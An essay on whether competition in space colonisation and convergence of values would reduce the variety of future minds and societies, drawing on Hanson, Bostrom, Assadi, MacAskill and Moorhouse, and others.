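Space could isolate people far more thoroughly than the sea isolates North Sentinel Island. A radio message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, roughly a third of the time our species has existed. Settlements that far apart could become very different before either heard from the other, and distance tends to preserve such differences once places are settled. But whoever reaches a star first can use its unclaimed resources to reach the next. After many such journeys, the settlers farthest out would mostly be those who use everything they have to go further, so the race for new places tends to remove differences.

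### Settlements that cannot confer

Inside the solar system, the communication delay would be manageable. Light takes about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience that as about 170 days, and empires held together when letters took that long.

Delays are much longer between stars. In Nautilus, the philosopher Émile P. Torres gives the example of Gliese 581, a relatively close star 20.4 light-years away. A ship that left in 2018 at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive around the end of this century, and news of its safe landing would take another 20 years to reach Earth. A question and its answer would take 41 years, or 41,000 years of experience for a mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human one.

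Software minds would still be less isolated than finches on separate islands, because a settlement could broadcast the plans for a mind for others to build. But plans from across the galaxy would be 100,000 years old when they arrived, and settlers would have little reason to replace their own designs with them. If technology were still improving, local designs would usually be better, and if it had stopped, everyone would probably have the best designs already.

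Most of this variety would lie between settlements. A ship can carry only a limited number of kinds of passenger, and the settlement it founds would start with those. If 1,000 settlements of equal size each held a single, different kind, the effective number of kinds would be 1,000, but each inhabitant would grow up knowing only one.

### The race to the next star

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson suggests that colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long will be outnumbered. His *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) turns this idea into a mathematical model that treats stars as "oases" in a desert. Colonists send out "seeds", self-sufficient craft that land at an oasis, build up industry and launch seeds of their own. They choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, how far and how fast to send them, and how heavily to shield them. A colony that stays longer can launch more seeds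 but launches them later. Seeds that fly farther gain more ground, but fewer survive the dust and cosmic rays on the way.

The average number of successors per colony is

*G* = (*R* − *F*) / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the colony's resources when it launches, *F* the cost of building a launcher, *C* the cost of each seed, and *A* the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. A lineage advances at a speed of *x*/*T*, the length of each hop divided by the time from one landing to the next. Hanson argues that the colonies at the very front will be those with the highest *x*/*T* that still keeps *G* at 1 or more.

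Suppose launchers take no resources to build and a colony's resources double every 12 years. A patient colony stays 100 years, then launches 1,000 seeds towards stars ten light-years away. The flight takes 20 years and one seed in 100 survives, so each colony has ten successors and the lineage advances ten light-years every 120 years. An impatient colony that left after 60 years could launch only about 100 seeds. On average one would survive, but the lineage would advance ten light-years every 80 years. After 12,000 years the impatient lineage would be 1,500 light-years out and the patient one 1,000. If enough impatient colonies set out, some of their lineages will survive, and the patient ones will find the best stars ahead already taken.

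A lineage that left even sooner would average less than one successor and die out. Selection for leaving sooner therefore stops when an average of one seed per colony survives, however many the colony launches. Shielding becomes extremely valuable. If one plain seed in a trillion would survive a flight with a constant risk of destruction, shielding that halved the risk per light-year would raise this to one in a million. A colony could then use up to a million times the resources on each shielded seed and still have at least as many survive.

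Hanson assumes that colonists start out with different preferences and are free to act on them. Those who stop to build cathedrals fall behind. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a later account for general readers, Hanson expects colonists at the leading edge to prefer similar oases, build similar colonies and stay for similar lengths of time. They might still find their lives good, but they would have converged on one way of life.

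The result assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to a star before landing there, that technology has stopped improving and everyone shares it, and that neighbouring colonies gain little by pooling their resources. It also assumes that descendants resemble their ancestors closely enough, over enough generations, for selection to work. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that these assumptions will hold for at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

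A government at home could also stop the race if it acted early enough. While the home economy is still growing quickly, the government can send richer and better-equipped ships to overtake anyone who left without permission. Once growth slows, those ships lose their advantage, and distant colonists can dodge weapons fired from far behind them. Hanson's earlier model suggests that colonists who want to win the race should wait until growth at home has slowed, which would be about when the government was losing its power to stop them.

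### What the race leaves behind

Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind still have their ancestors' urge to keep up, so they leave again as soon as they can. The region behind them would contain abandoned equipment and resources that take too long to exploit, with very few inhabitants.

A slower wave of colonists with different preferences might later live on those resources, as one lineage in Lenski's flasks lives on another's waste. If the second wave started from the same place and travelled at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would have reached about half the volume.

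Soon after Hanson began circulating the idea, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions and not in their interiors. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list message from March 1998, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay free of it for long, but said someone would have to work out a model.

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson is more hopeful about the interior. Leaving a few settlers behind barely handicaps a frontier lineage, so selection against doing so is weak. Even if settlers remained at only a few oases, they could repopulate the empty ones around them. Since Hanson also assumes the first occupants can repel invaders, the mixture of kinds in a region would depend on which lineages happened to leave settlers there and what those settlers wanted. He calls the settlers' strategies "somewhat arbitrary", because the race did little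 to shape them.

Most of the settled volume would be in this interior. In a sphere 10,000 light-years in radius, the outermost 100 light-years make up 3% of the volume. A uniform frontier could therefore surround a very diverse region, though every settler in it would descend from colonists who had been good at racing.

That ancestry need not mean that they all had the same values. Shulman's *Spreading happiness to stars* (2012) points out that a seed would already need to carry an enormous amount of technical knowledge. Adding instructions about how to live after the race might increase that amount by one part in a billion and slow the seed by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, the seed would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which matters much less than luck. Colonists who all behaved the same way on the frontier could therefore carry plans for thousands of different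 societies. They could also carry plans for unchanged humans, if machines could grow and raise them on arrival.

Hanson accepted this in a comment on the essay, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control to race as hard as everyone else and then stop. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it.

Such patient colonists would also have a natural time to stop, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach and only a finite number can ever be settled. Once colonists have taken all the galaxies they can reach, nobody gains by using more resources to go faster. Without this limit, even a delay of one part in a trillion would eventually determine who got nearly everything.

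Longer hops leave fewer generations for selection to act. At ten light-years a hop, a lineage would need 10,000 generations to cross the galaxy. If one type gained 0.1% on another in each generation, the ratio between them would change by a factor of about 22,000. If hops were long enough to cross in three generations, the ratio would change by only 0.3%. Sandberg's *Space races* draws this contrast between Hanson's settlers, who make many short hops, and a model of long-range settlement with few generations. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an extreme version, a claim by Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. This would nearly eliminate selection between galaxies, but a single sender could also fill them all with one kind of life.

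### Whether a settled star could be held

A slow-growing society can keep its star only if it can defend it. In his case for a varied interior, Hanson assumes that this is easy. An invader has to bring everything across light-years of space, while the defenders can use the resources of a whole star system. He therefore expects an invasion to take more resources than the system is worth, even to a very patient invader. An attacker might have enough resources for long-distance weapons, but these would destroy the system without letting the attacker use it.

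At high speeds, a small object can do immense damage. One kilogram travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 million tonnes of TNT, more than 200 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Defenders might also get little warning. If an attacker ten light-years away fired a weapon at 99% of the speed of light, it would arrive about five weeks after the light from its launch. People on a planet couldn't dodge it, though minds living in thousands of small habitats could keep changing course.

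Carlsmith is startled by how confident people often are that space warfare favours the defender. If they are wrong, a society that wanted to live quietly would have to keep building weapons to match its neighbours, and could not expect power-maximisers to agree to limits.

Someone replying online to Carlsmith's talk in 2025 put the probability that defence would have the advantage in most respects at perhaps 80%. On that view, letting power-maximisers expand freely would reduce the future's expected value by only about 20%. The estimate is a personal judgement. A 20% expected loss here means roughly a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything, and anyone who wants variety to last might prefer to give up a fifth of the future for certain. The commenter did favour serious precautions if defence turned out to be difficult, or while nobody knew.

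Easy defence protects only what a society has already settled. The same commenter worried that a race to launch probes would disadvantage people who wanted to think carefully first. Another worry was vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a small region of space collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. If anyone could trigger it, a tiny group could destroy all the others despite their border defences.

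### Neighbours who have become strangers

The political scientist Daniel Deudney fears the divergence that advocates of variety hope for. His book *Dark Skies* (2020) argues, according to Crawford's *Brightening the Skies*, that expansion into space would create unacceptable risks, particularly of wars between planets that could destroy civilisation. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *Dark Skies* (2023), says that Bostrom imagines an immense number of future people, while Deudney imagines the same number of aliens. The reviewer adds that separate species might make biological warfare more practical, because an attacker would have less to fear from a disease that infected only the enemy's species.

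The reviewer also thinks Deudney places little moral value on most beings that have adapted to new environments. This is a separate matter from war, since someone who valued those beings could still fear what they would do to each other.

Torres, who drew on Deudney's work before the book came out, sets out the argument in more detail. Like Nielsen, Torres expects new species and cultures to develop on separate worlds. Eventually, neighbours can't interpret each other's intentions and may doubt that the others are conscious. Each arms itself in case the other attacks and takes the other's weapons as evidence of hostile plans. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

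On Earth, a government can break this cycle by punishing whoever attacks first, but a government many light-years away could not respond in time. The threat of retaliation may not deter attacks either, because among the billions of species Torres imagines, the victim might not know whom to punish. A peaceful society that fears a future attack then has a reason to strike first.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He agrees that planning for space should take the risk of great suffering seriously, but calls Torres's picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". He worries that such scepticism will delay or prevent a flourishing future.

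Differences alone don't cause wars. Han China and the ancient Maya had almost nothing in common and never fought, because neither could reach the other. The argument therefore depends on the existence of weapons that can cross between stars using few resources and are hard to stop. If such weapons exist, they threaten variety even in peacetime, because every society has to put much of its wealth into arms. Societies that had become different in form would then have to live in increasingly similar ways.

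Deudney and Torres both recommend waiting. *Review of Dark Skies* (Perkovich, 2022) quotes Deudney as saying that for the foreseeable future our best strategy is to "stay home" and put our own planet in order. He still supports space projects that improve nuclear security or protect the environment. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Danaher, 2018) quotes Torres's stronger conclusion about colonisation: "the longer the delay, the better".

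Perkovich observes that staying home would take self-restraint, and that neither billionaires nor governments are known for it. If only some stayed, that could make things worse, because those who cared least about the danger would claim the first stars. Staying home would work only if someone could stop everyone from leaving.

### Settlers who carry the law with them

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could instead govern distant settlers by giving them all a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, so it wouldn't have to send police across the galaxy. One of those laws would require settlers to give their own successors the same desire, and another would require them to check each successor more thoroughly as technology improved.

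The checking would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If settlers occupied 100 billion stars and one settlement in a million abandoned the law, 100,000 settlements would be outside it. Keeping the chance of even one defection to about 1% would require a failure rate of one in ten trillion. Bostrom wants the probability of defection to approach zero over time, but the probability for each settlement would also have to fall faster than the number of settlements grew. If each generation had ten times as many settlements as the last and the risk for each fell only fivefold, the expected number of defections would double every generation.

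Law-keepers might contain a few outlaws in the interior, since they would surround them. Outlaws on the frontier would have open space ahead, so law-keepers could contain them only if they were already travelling about as fast as anyone could. Shulman's figures suggest that carrying the law itself would hardly slow the law-keepers down, but keeping up might force them to live like every other frontier colonist for as long as the race lasted.

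The law could protect a lot of variety if it contained only a few rules, such as a ban on attacking neighbours. Settlers would all want to keep those rules but could differ in everything else. However, they would have to interpret the rules without asking anyone. Two settlements 50,000 light-years apart would need at least 100,000 years to resolve a dispute about what counts as an attack, and by then both might have changed beyond recognition. Bostrom says a singleton could postpone large-scale settlement until it had the technology to keep itself stable. It would also need to anticipate most of the difficult cases before the first ships left.

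### A civilisation that accepted no limits

Bostrom's singleton can safely restrain its members because it has no outside competitors. An alien civilisation that put all its resources into growth would be such a competitor. On a mailing list, Hanson (2003) made the general point that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe.

Some astronomers have expected aliens to be more restrained. Michael Papagiannis, quoted in Hanson's 1998 paper, argued that only civilisations that gave up endless material growth would survive the limits of their own star system. Carl Sagan and William Newman also thought that aggressive societies would destroy themselves before spreading far. They recognised that restraint would have to extend to every state and individual within a civilisation. That is a lot to expect, and one expansionist group that survived and left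 home could settle more stars than all the restrained civilisations together.

Astronomical observations offer little guidance. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars that found no sign of anything intercepting even 1% of any star's light. We would expect this result if civilisations were extremely rare, but Hanson argues that it might also fit a wave of colonists who passed through long ago, took whatever allowed fast growth and left the rest. Astronomers could look for two things his model predicts, a distant wall of colonisation and a local shortage of the resources most useful to colonists.

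A questioner at Carlsmith's talk suggested that if there are alien power-maximisers, we can win only by starting with more resources than they have, so we should estimate the chance that they exist and otherwise live by our own values. But two civilisations could also end up sharing a border, and some kinds of restraint would lose much less territory than others. If two civilisations start a billion light-years apart and both expand at nearly the speed of light, they will meet after each has travelled 500 million light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. If one starts a million years late because it is perfecting its laws, it will get 499.5 million light-years. If it starts on time but travels at 80% of the speed of light, it will get only about 444 million.

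So Bostrom's delay would put Earth's civilisation at almost no disadvantage against distant aliens, provided that nobody else left Earth during it. After the two civilisations met, the law-keepers would have to hold the border. They could exempt border settlements from most restrictions and let those in the interior live as they liked, as Wei Dai's question about borders suggests. The interior would then depend on the goodwill of heavily armed settlements, which might have spent millions of years under selection for success in war.

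## Whether different minds would come to share values

Bostrom's settlers would all keep the same law because their makers designed them to want to obey it. Minds might also come to want the same things without being designed to, by learning the same facts and thinking about them for long enough. Values would then become less varied even if every lineage survived.

Agreement would also remove much of the reason to compete, and minds with a single shared goal would have no reason to race one another. Assadi gives the example of a socialist and a conservative who each want to educate the public by handing out political literature. They can't share the costs and distribute more, as two socialists could, because each thinks the other's leaflets do harm. Assadi therefore asks whether moral and political aims will converge, and reviews three arguments that they might.

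### Disputes about facts

Many moral disputes may really be about what works. A socialist and a conservative might both want poor people to live better and disagree only about which policies would achieve it. If so, better social science should bring them closer to agreement. This assumes that they already share their ultimate aims, that good evidence will become available, and that both will accept it.

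William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people agree about health, wealth and freedom largely because these are useful for almost any purpose, and they doubt that people's ultimate aims are so similar. Suppose one person thinks a life is good if it is pleasant, and another thinks it is good if people get what they want. Today they can both start by curing malaria. If they had complete control over how minds work, the first might create beings in featureless bliss who want hardly anything, and the second might consider those lives nearly worthless. Although more knowledge would settle their disputes about means, their different ends would become apparent as they gained more power.

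Some of today's agreement on values also comes from pressure to conform. The American government pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so the pressure seems to have changed what people sincerely believe. A settlement many light-years from its neighbours would face no such pressure.

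### If there are moral truths

If some moral facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks, and reasoning can discover them, good reasoners should come to agree about ethics as they do about physics. This would apply to uploads, AIs built from scratch and aliens as much as to humans, because they wouldn't need similar starting points. But their aims would converge only if they also acted on what they discovered.

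MacAskill and Moorhouse think the weak point in the case for convergence is whether minds would be motivated to learn the moral truth and act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it doesn't, every mind could know the moral truth and ignore it, as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. If it does, a mind that likes its present life has a reason to avoid learning the truth, because knowing it could motivate the mind to change how it lives. The stranger the truth is, the more minds are likely to resist learning it.

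Perhaps very rich beings would be more willing to act on moral beliefs, since they would have already met their own needs. Billionaires are the closest test we have. They own about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. But according to a note in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, they reinvest most of their income, and giving may be 20% to 50% of what they spend. That is less discouraging than 6%, but it doesn't show that their gifts serve the same aims.

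### Reflection without moral truths

Even if there are no moral facts of this kind, people might converge by improving the values they already have. A person's ideal values could be the ones she would hold after correcting her mistakes and thinking for a very long time. If everyone used the same method of reflection, they might all arrive at the same values. Assadi thinks this is possible but less likely than agreement based on moral truths, because there might be many equally good methods, and people who start with different values might reach different results even with the same method.

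Two people could largely agree on values and still want very different futures. If both decide that only total happiness matters, they still have to agree on which experiences are the happiest. This is difficult because the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no obvious ingredient in common. Software minds might also have millions of kinds of experience that no human has ever had, and human nature gives us little reason to expect that everyone would choose the same kind as the happiest.

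MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to a walk with random turns. Two people who start together and walk ten metres must still be close, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. In the simplest version of this model, the typical distance between them grows as the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart.

This assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards any place. If each step is one unit long, two walkers will typically be about 141 units apart after 10,000 steps. But even a weak pull towards a common point would eventually outweigh the wandering. If each step also took them 1% of the way back to that point, the distance between them would level off at about 10 units.

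A reader of *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their essay, suggested that although most people do not look for moral truth, the few who do might gradually pull everyone else toward it. Moorhouse replied that the ideas that spread best may not be the true ones. If so, minds might still converge on mistaken moral views.

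### How much agreement to expect

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it "pretty unlikely" that people will widely agree on the right values and be guided by them, but they give no probability. MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, has an expected value of 5% to 10% of the best achievable. That figure averages over many possible outcomes and is not the chance that people will agree.

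They also doubt the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens. Shared human preferences are too vague to pick out one future from so many, so if humans did agree, the cause would probably be something that could persuade other minds too, such as very strong arguments or the nature of pleasure. They think it more likely that either hardly anyone would converge or many humans, AIs and aliens would. If they are right, a world of very different minds might not be much harder to unite than a world of humans.

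Their standard for agreement is very high, because they think nearly all possible futures fall far short of the best. People could disagree by that standard and still be alike enough to live in much the same way. So the doubts about agreement are only weak evidence that ways of life would stay varied.

### Trading instead of agreeing

People who want different things can often trade so that each gets most of what they want. Suppose environmentalists and utilitarians each own half of the Earth and half of a billion distant galaxies. The environmentalists care only about the Earth's wild places, while the utilitarians want as much joy as possible, wherever it is. If the environmentalists trade their galaxies for the other half of the Earth, each side goes from having half of what it wants to nearly all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a near-best future is this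 kind of trade, combined with some people coming to hold the right values.

Trade also helps protect variety, because each group can use its share in its own way. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who think a great future would have radically different values and perhaps different kinds of beings. He thinks the two groups may be able to make a deal.

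Groups with similar values may find it harder to trade. If two groups both want as many galaxies as possible, every galaxy one group gains is one the other loses. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both value worship but disagree about which god deserves it. Either could probably strike a better deal with someone who cares mainly about the environment. Partial convergence could therefore worsen conflict if everyone came to want the same things but still disagreed about who should benefit.

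Threats are another danger. A group that cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them unless animal lovers hand over their resources. Suppose that, of every 100 units of resources, one goes into carrying out such threats and the other 99 produce good things. If one unit of bad cancels 100 units of good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1. If good and bad count equally, the total is 98, only 2 less than without threats. How much trade improves the outcome when values differ therefore depends on whether someone can prevent threats and on how heavily suffering counts.

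### What human cultures have done so far

Growing contact and wealth over the past few decades have not brought people's values together overall. The World Values Survey has questioned people since 1981. Among about 406,000 people in 76 countries, national averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round. Differences between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality can be justified, and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between each country's first and latest rounds, the share of people who chose obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

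Rising incomes did not always have the same effect on values. Average income in both Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. But neighbouring countries have become more alike, and the global divergence has slowed.

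Forethought cautions that the results of such comparisons depend on which values researchers choose and how they weigh them. Everyday customs may also follow a different pattern from views about divorce or abortion. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 such norms. These surveys are decent evidence against the idea that trade and television soon make everyone think alike. They are much weaker evidence of what people would believe after thousands of years of careful reflection, since the respondents have done nothing like that.

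Languages have converged much more clearly. There are about 7,000 today, and linguists consider roughly two-fifths of them endangered. About 12% of people speak Mandarin as their first language, and weighting languages by their native speakers gives an effective number of only about 40. Losing thousands of the smallest languages would greatly reduce the total but barely change the effective number, because so few people speak them.

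A small language, like a rare module, is at a disadvantage simply because few others use it, so parents may raise their children in a bigger language without thinking it is better. Some values are also more useful when others share them. A trader gains by following the same rules about contracts as everyone else, but a person can pray alone to a god nobody else has heard of. We might therefore expect distant minds to converge more on how to deal with each other than on what to live for.

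### A world culture without rivals

Hanson worries about what would happen if most of humanity came to share one culture. He calls the problem cultural drift. Every culture's norms keep changing, partly by chance, and many of the changes do harm that people don't notice for generations. When there were thousands of small cultures, those that drifted into bad habits shrank, lost wars or copied more successful neighbours. Hanson thinks that trade, travel and mass media have since merged many of them, while peace and wealth have made cultures less likely to die out from harmful norms. Norms now change faster, and harmful changes are less likely to be corrected. His main example is the fall in birth rates, which are below replacement level in most rich countries. Assadi cites Hanson's related claim that national elites are merging into one global elite that could eventually become a kind of world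 government.

Suppose that in each generation a culture has a one-in-ten chance of adopting a habit that will ruin it. A single world culture would have about a 35% chance of avoiding this for ten generations. Of 100 separate cultures, about 35 would avoid it and could spread into the places the others had left.

The example assumes that nobody can recognise a ruinous habit and give it up. A world culture could run experiments and argue about the results, and it might contain cities, firms and religions different enough to learn from. The survey results suggest that humanity is still far from having one culture. Hanson can answer that countries with opposite views on divorce have often adopted the same long schooling and small families. He can add that people seldom judge a norm by whether it helps their culture survive, but competition between cultures corrects mistakes only if some cultures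 fail.

If he is right, convergence could also undo itself, since groups that keep apart and have many children, such as the Amish, would gradually replace the shrinking world culture.

### Agreeing on a goal, and agreeing to differ

Shared values could make lives almost identical or leave them as varied as before, depending on what the values are. Suppose everyone agrees to produce as much happiness as possible, and engineers know how to build 1,000 kinds of mind. The best kind produces 100 units of happiness from each unit of energy, the next best 99, and the rest less. Giving energy to any kind but the best reduces the total, so everyone will agree to build only that one. A 1% difference in efficiency then reduces the effective number of kinds from as many as 1,000 to 1, even without competition.

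A shared goal makes lives uniform if a billionth copy of the best life adds as much value as the first, but it can protect variety if repetition counts for less. Suppose people value each kind of life at its quality multiplied by the square root of the energy it receives, so that more of the same matters less. The best plan then gives each kind energy in proportion to the square of its quality. With only the top two kinds, the split would be 50.5% and 49.5%.

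People might instead agree only on how to live with those who disagree. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a liberal future in which nobody may impose an ideal on others and anyone may leave a community. If 1,000 communities, including monasteries, casinos and towns of unchanged humans, shared only these two rules, they would have converged on one value but kept 1,000 ways of life. One community could be devoted to producing the most happiness, as long as it did not try to convert the others by force.

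Freedom to leave could still reduce this variety. Suppose 1% of the people in every other community move to the same popular city each year, nobody moves back, and births only replace deaths. The other communities will have about 37% of their original population after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. *Mapping Positive Visions* would accept this result if people had chosen freely, but not if competition had effectively forced them to move. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a monk might leave for the city because he prefers it or because his monastery can no longer pay for its computers.

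## Rules and powers that could hold variety in place

A monastery that can't pay for its computers might survive if its neighbours subsidised it, or if it owned enough to live on and nobody could take its property. Subsidies would need rules that people will keep, and protecting the property would need either rules or very good defences. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world in which competition leads to an outcome that almost nobody would have chosen.

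He compares the outcome with what the most powerful actors could have agreed on before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied counts as chosen, and so does a world with elections and markets that people set up on purpose. He treats extinction as a separate category.

An evolutionary future need not be bad or uniform. It could contain ten thousand ruthless species that nobody wanted. Preventing an evolutionary future gives people the chance to protect variety, but they might instead all agree to live in the same way.

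Assadi describes two ways competition could have a lasting effect on the future. Technology might stop advancing, so that one set of practices stays the most competitive forever. Or competition might change what agents want, so that even if they later gained control of their future, they would choose something their ancestors would have rejected. He warns that recent history may make both seem less likely than they are, because technology has been changing quickly. For example, successive wars usually differ so much that generals are criticized for preparing for the last one. Selection has little time to eliminate slightly uncompetitive practices during such rapid change, but would have plenty if technology stopped advancing.

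### Three barriers and a lower bound

Assadi thinks any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Several powers could agree to avoid such practices and keep to the agreement. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each society could safely ignore its rivals. The foragers of the Andaman Islands were protected in this last way for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

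The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each of these is one half, the result is 12.5%. The figures are illustrative, since Assadi gives no estimate. The result is a minimum because a barrier makes it possible to choose the future but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. A world government, for example, might still let competition decide.

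The calculation also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three barriers are missing. It might not be, for example because competition could happen to produce a world that people would have chosen anyway. If an evolutionary future were only 60% likely without the barriers, the estimate would fall from 12.5% to 7.5%. Assadi also notes that the figure should be lower if humanity might first die out or lose power to uncontrolled AI. A one-in-five chance of that would reduce 12.5% to 10%.

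The word "given" matters because the barriers could fail for the same reason. If nobody can form a world government because no country can check what the others are doing, treaties would probably fail too. If the second and third probabilities are 80% instead of 50%, the result rises to 32%. For someone who is 90% sure of getting each barrier, even after the earlier ones have failed, the result is one in 1,000. Assadi argues that a person can dismiss the danger only by being very confident about at least one barrier.

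History doesn't justify that confidence about world government. Human organisation has grown from bands to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the world. Assadi suggests that a sudden acceleration in growth could let one country conquer the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and he imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15% to 95%. The 95% figure may be too high, since the same growth relative to the rest of the world would take the country to about 75%. Even 95% might not be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of the influence.

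### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom starts from the possibility that unguided evolution would eliminate eudaemonic agents. He considers two remedies: preventing their rivals from arising, and changing the conditions so that those rivals no longer win.

He thinks prevention cannot be enough, because even perfectly copied minds change as they learn. To rule out every dangerous change, a society might have to ban personal experiments, enhancement and social reform, and he calls the result a fossilised world. He also thinks prevention would come too late, because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure or outsource most of their minds if this let them multiply, and he sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical. He would reserve prevention for clear dangers, such as powerful AIs hostile to human values.

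The remaining option is to change which traits make a mind fit. Bostrom objects to calling this help for the weak, because laws and institutions already affect who prospers in any society. The crudest method would be to ban minds from outsourcing their functions, but this would be wasteful because outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many tasks. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing would continue where it brought the largest gains.

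The earlier example of the spenders and reinvestors shows roughly how large a tax is needed. Both groups earn 10% a year, but the spenders use a fifth of their return to live well, so they grow at 8%. A 20% tax on the reinvestors' returns would slow them to 8% too, and the spenders' share would stop falling. If the two groups owned equal amounts, a 10% tax would be enough, provided the government gave the money to the spenders and they saved it. Both would then grow at 9%.

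But a flat tax has to be exactly right. At 19% instead of 20%, with no subsidy, the reinvestors would grow at 8.1%, and spenders who began with 99% of all resources would hold only half after about 4,600 years. A tax that rises with the reinvestors' share would correct itself. Suppose the rate is 40% multiplied by their share of total wealth. They would then pay more than 20% when they owned more than half of everything and less than 20% when they owned less, so their share would settle at half.

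Bostrom wants to restrain only the types that would leave eudaemonic agents with fewer resources in total, not to tax harmless or useful types out of existence.

The tax is hard to sustain if only one country adopts it. Suppose all wealth in that country grows at 8% a year, while wealth in an untaxed neighbour grows at 10%. If they start out equal, the first country's share of their combined wealth will fall to 12% in a century and 1% in 230 years. Its reinvestors may also move next door. Bostrom concludes that selection would start again between countries, and that countries protecting enjoyment would eventually become marginal, die out or abandon the policy. Only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, has no outside competitors.

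### Whether a local power must lose

Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an extremely powerful machine. He also counts a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code so widespread that it enforces itself. His argument therefore requires worldwide coordination, but not necessarily a world state. Much of what Assadi lists separately as coordination between powers would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

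Assadi's evidence that people can coordinate without a ruler includes the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described. In the 1970s the fishers agreed to limit the number of licences. They divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with each other, and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, so over the year everyone had a turn at the good spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was easy because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the person whose turn it was.

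The fishers had several advantages that rival civilisations might lack. They were neighbours with similar boats, they all wanted there to be fish the next year, and none of them could make a thousand copies of himself. They also had some involvement from the state, since Ostrom records that they deposited their list of fishing spots with the mayor and the local police each year.

The campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, is closer to what Bostrom's argument requires, because it involved sovereign states. Nearly all of them gave up the chemicals, although no world government could force them to. But substitutes were available, so countries gave up little by complying, and the treaty restricted trade with those that stayed out. Scientists could also detect cheating. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, they noticed the change in the atmosphere and traced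 much of it to eastern China, and the emissions later fell. A ban on the most competitive way to live would require a far larger sacrifice, and atmospheric measurements would not reveal a secret group of software minds.

These cases show that powers can coordinate without a ruler, but they are weak evidence that this would work when the stakes are highest. Agreements are also less likely to hold when more powers are involved. If each power independently has a 99% chance of keeping an agreement for a century, the chance that all of them keep it is 98% for two powers but only about 61% for fifty.

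At the workshop in July 2025, two speakers disagreed about a similar question. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition sometimes pushes states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which states can preserve their citizens' welfare under some conditions, such as when only two states compete.

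Better technology might make large agreements easier to keep. Assadi describes two obstacles that can defeat even rational negotiators. One is private information, since a country may be unable to prove how strong it is without revealing something that would weaken it. The other is that promises may not be enforceable. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the disputed land, but the land would make that country stronger, and it might then ask for the rest.

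One proposal is for each country to deposit a large sum that it loses if it breaks the treaty. Another is for rivals to build machines together that enforce the treaty automatically, but each would have to be sure that the other had not hidden something in the design. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear warheads correctly while letting one side cheat. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. Some people expect AIs to avoid this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi is unconvinced, because a neural network's workings may be no more transparent to the AI than our brains are to us.

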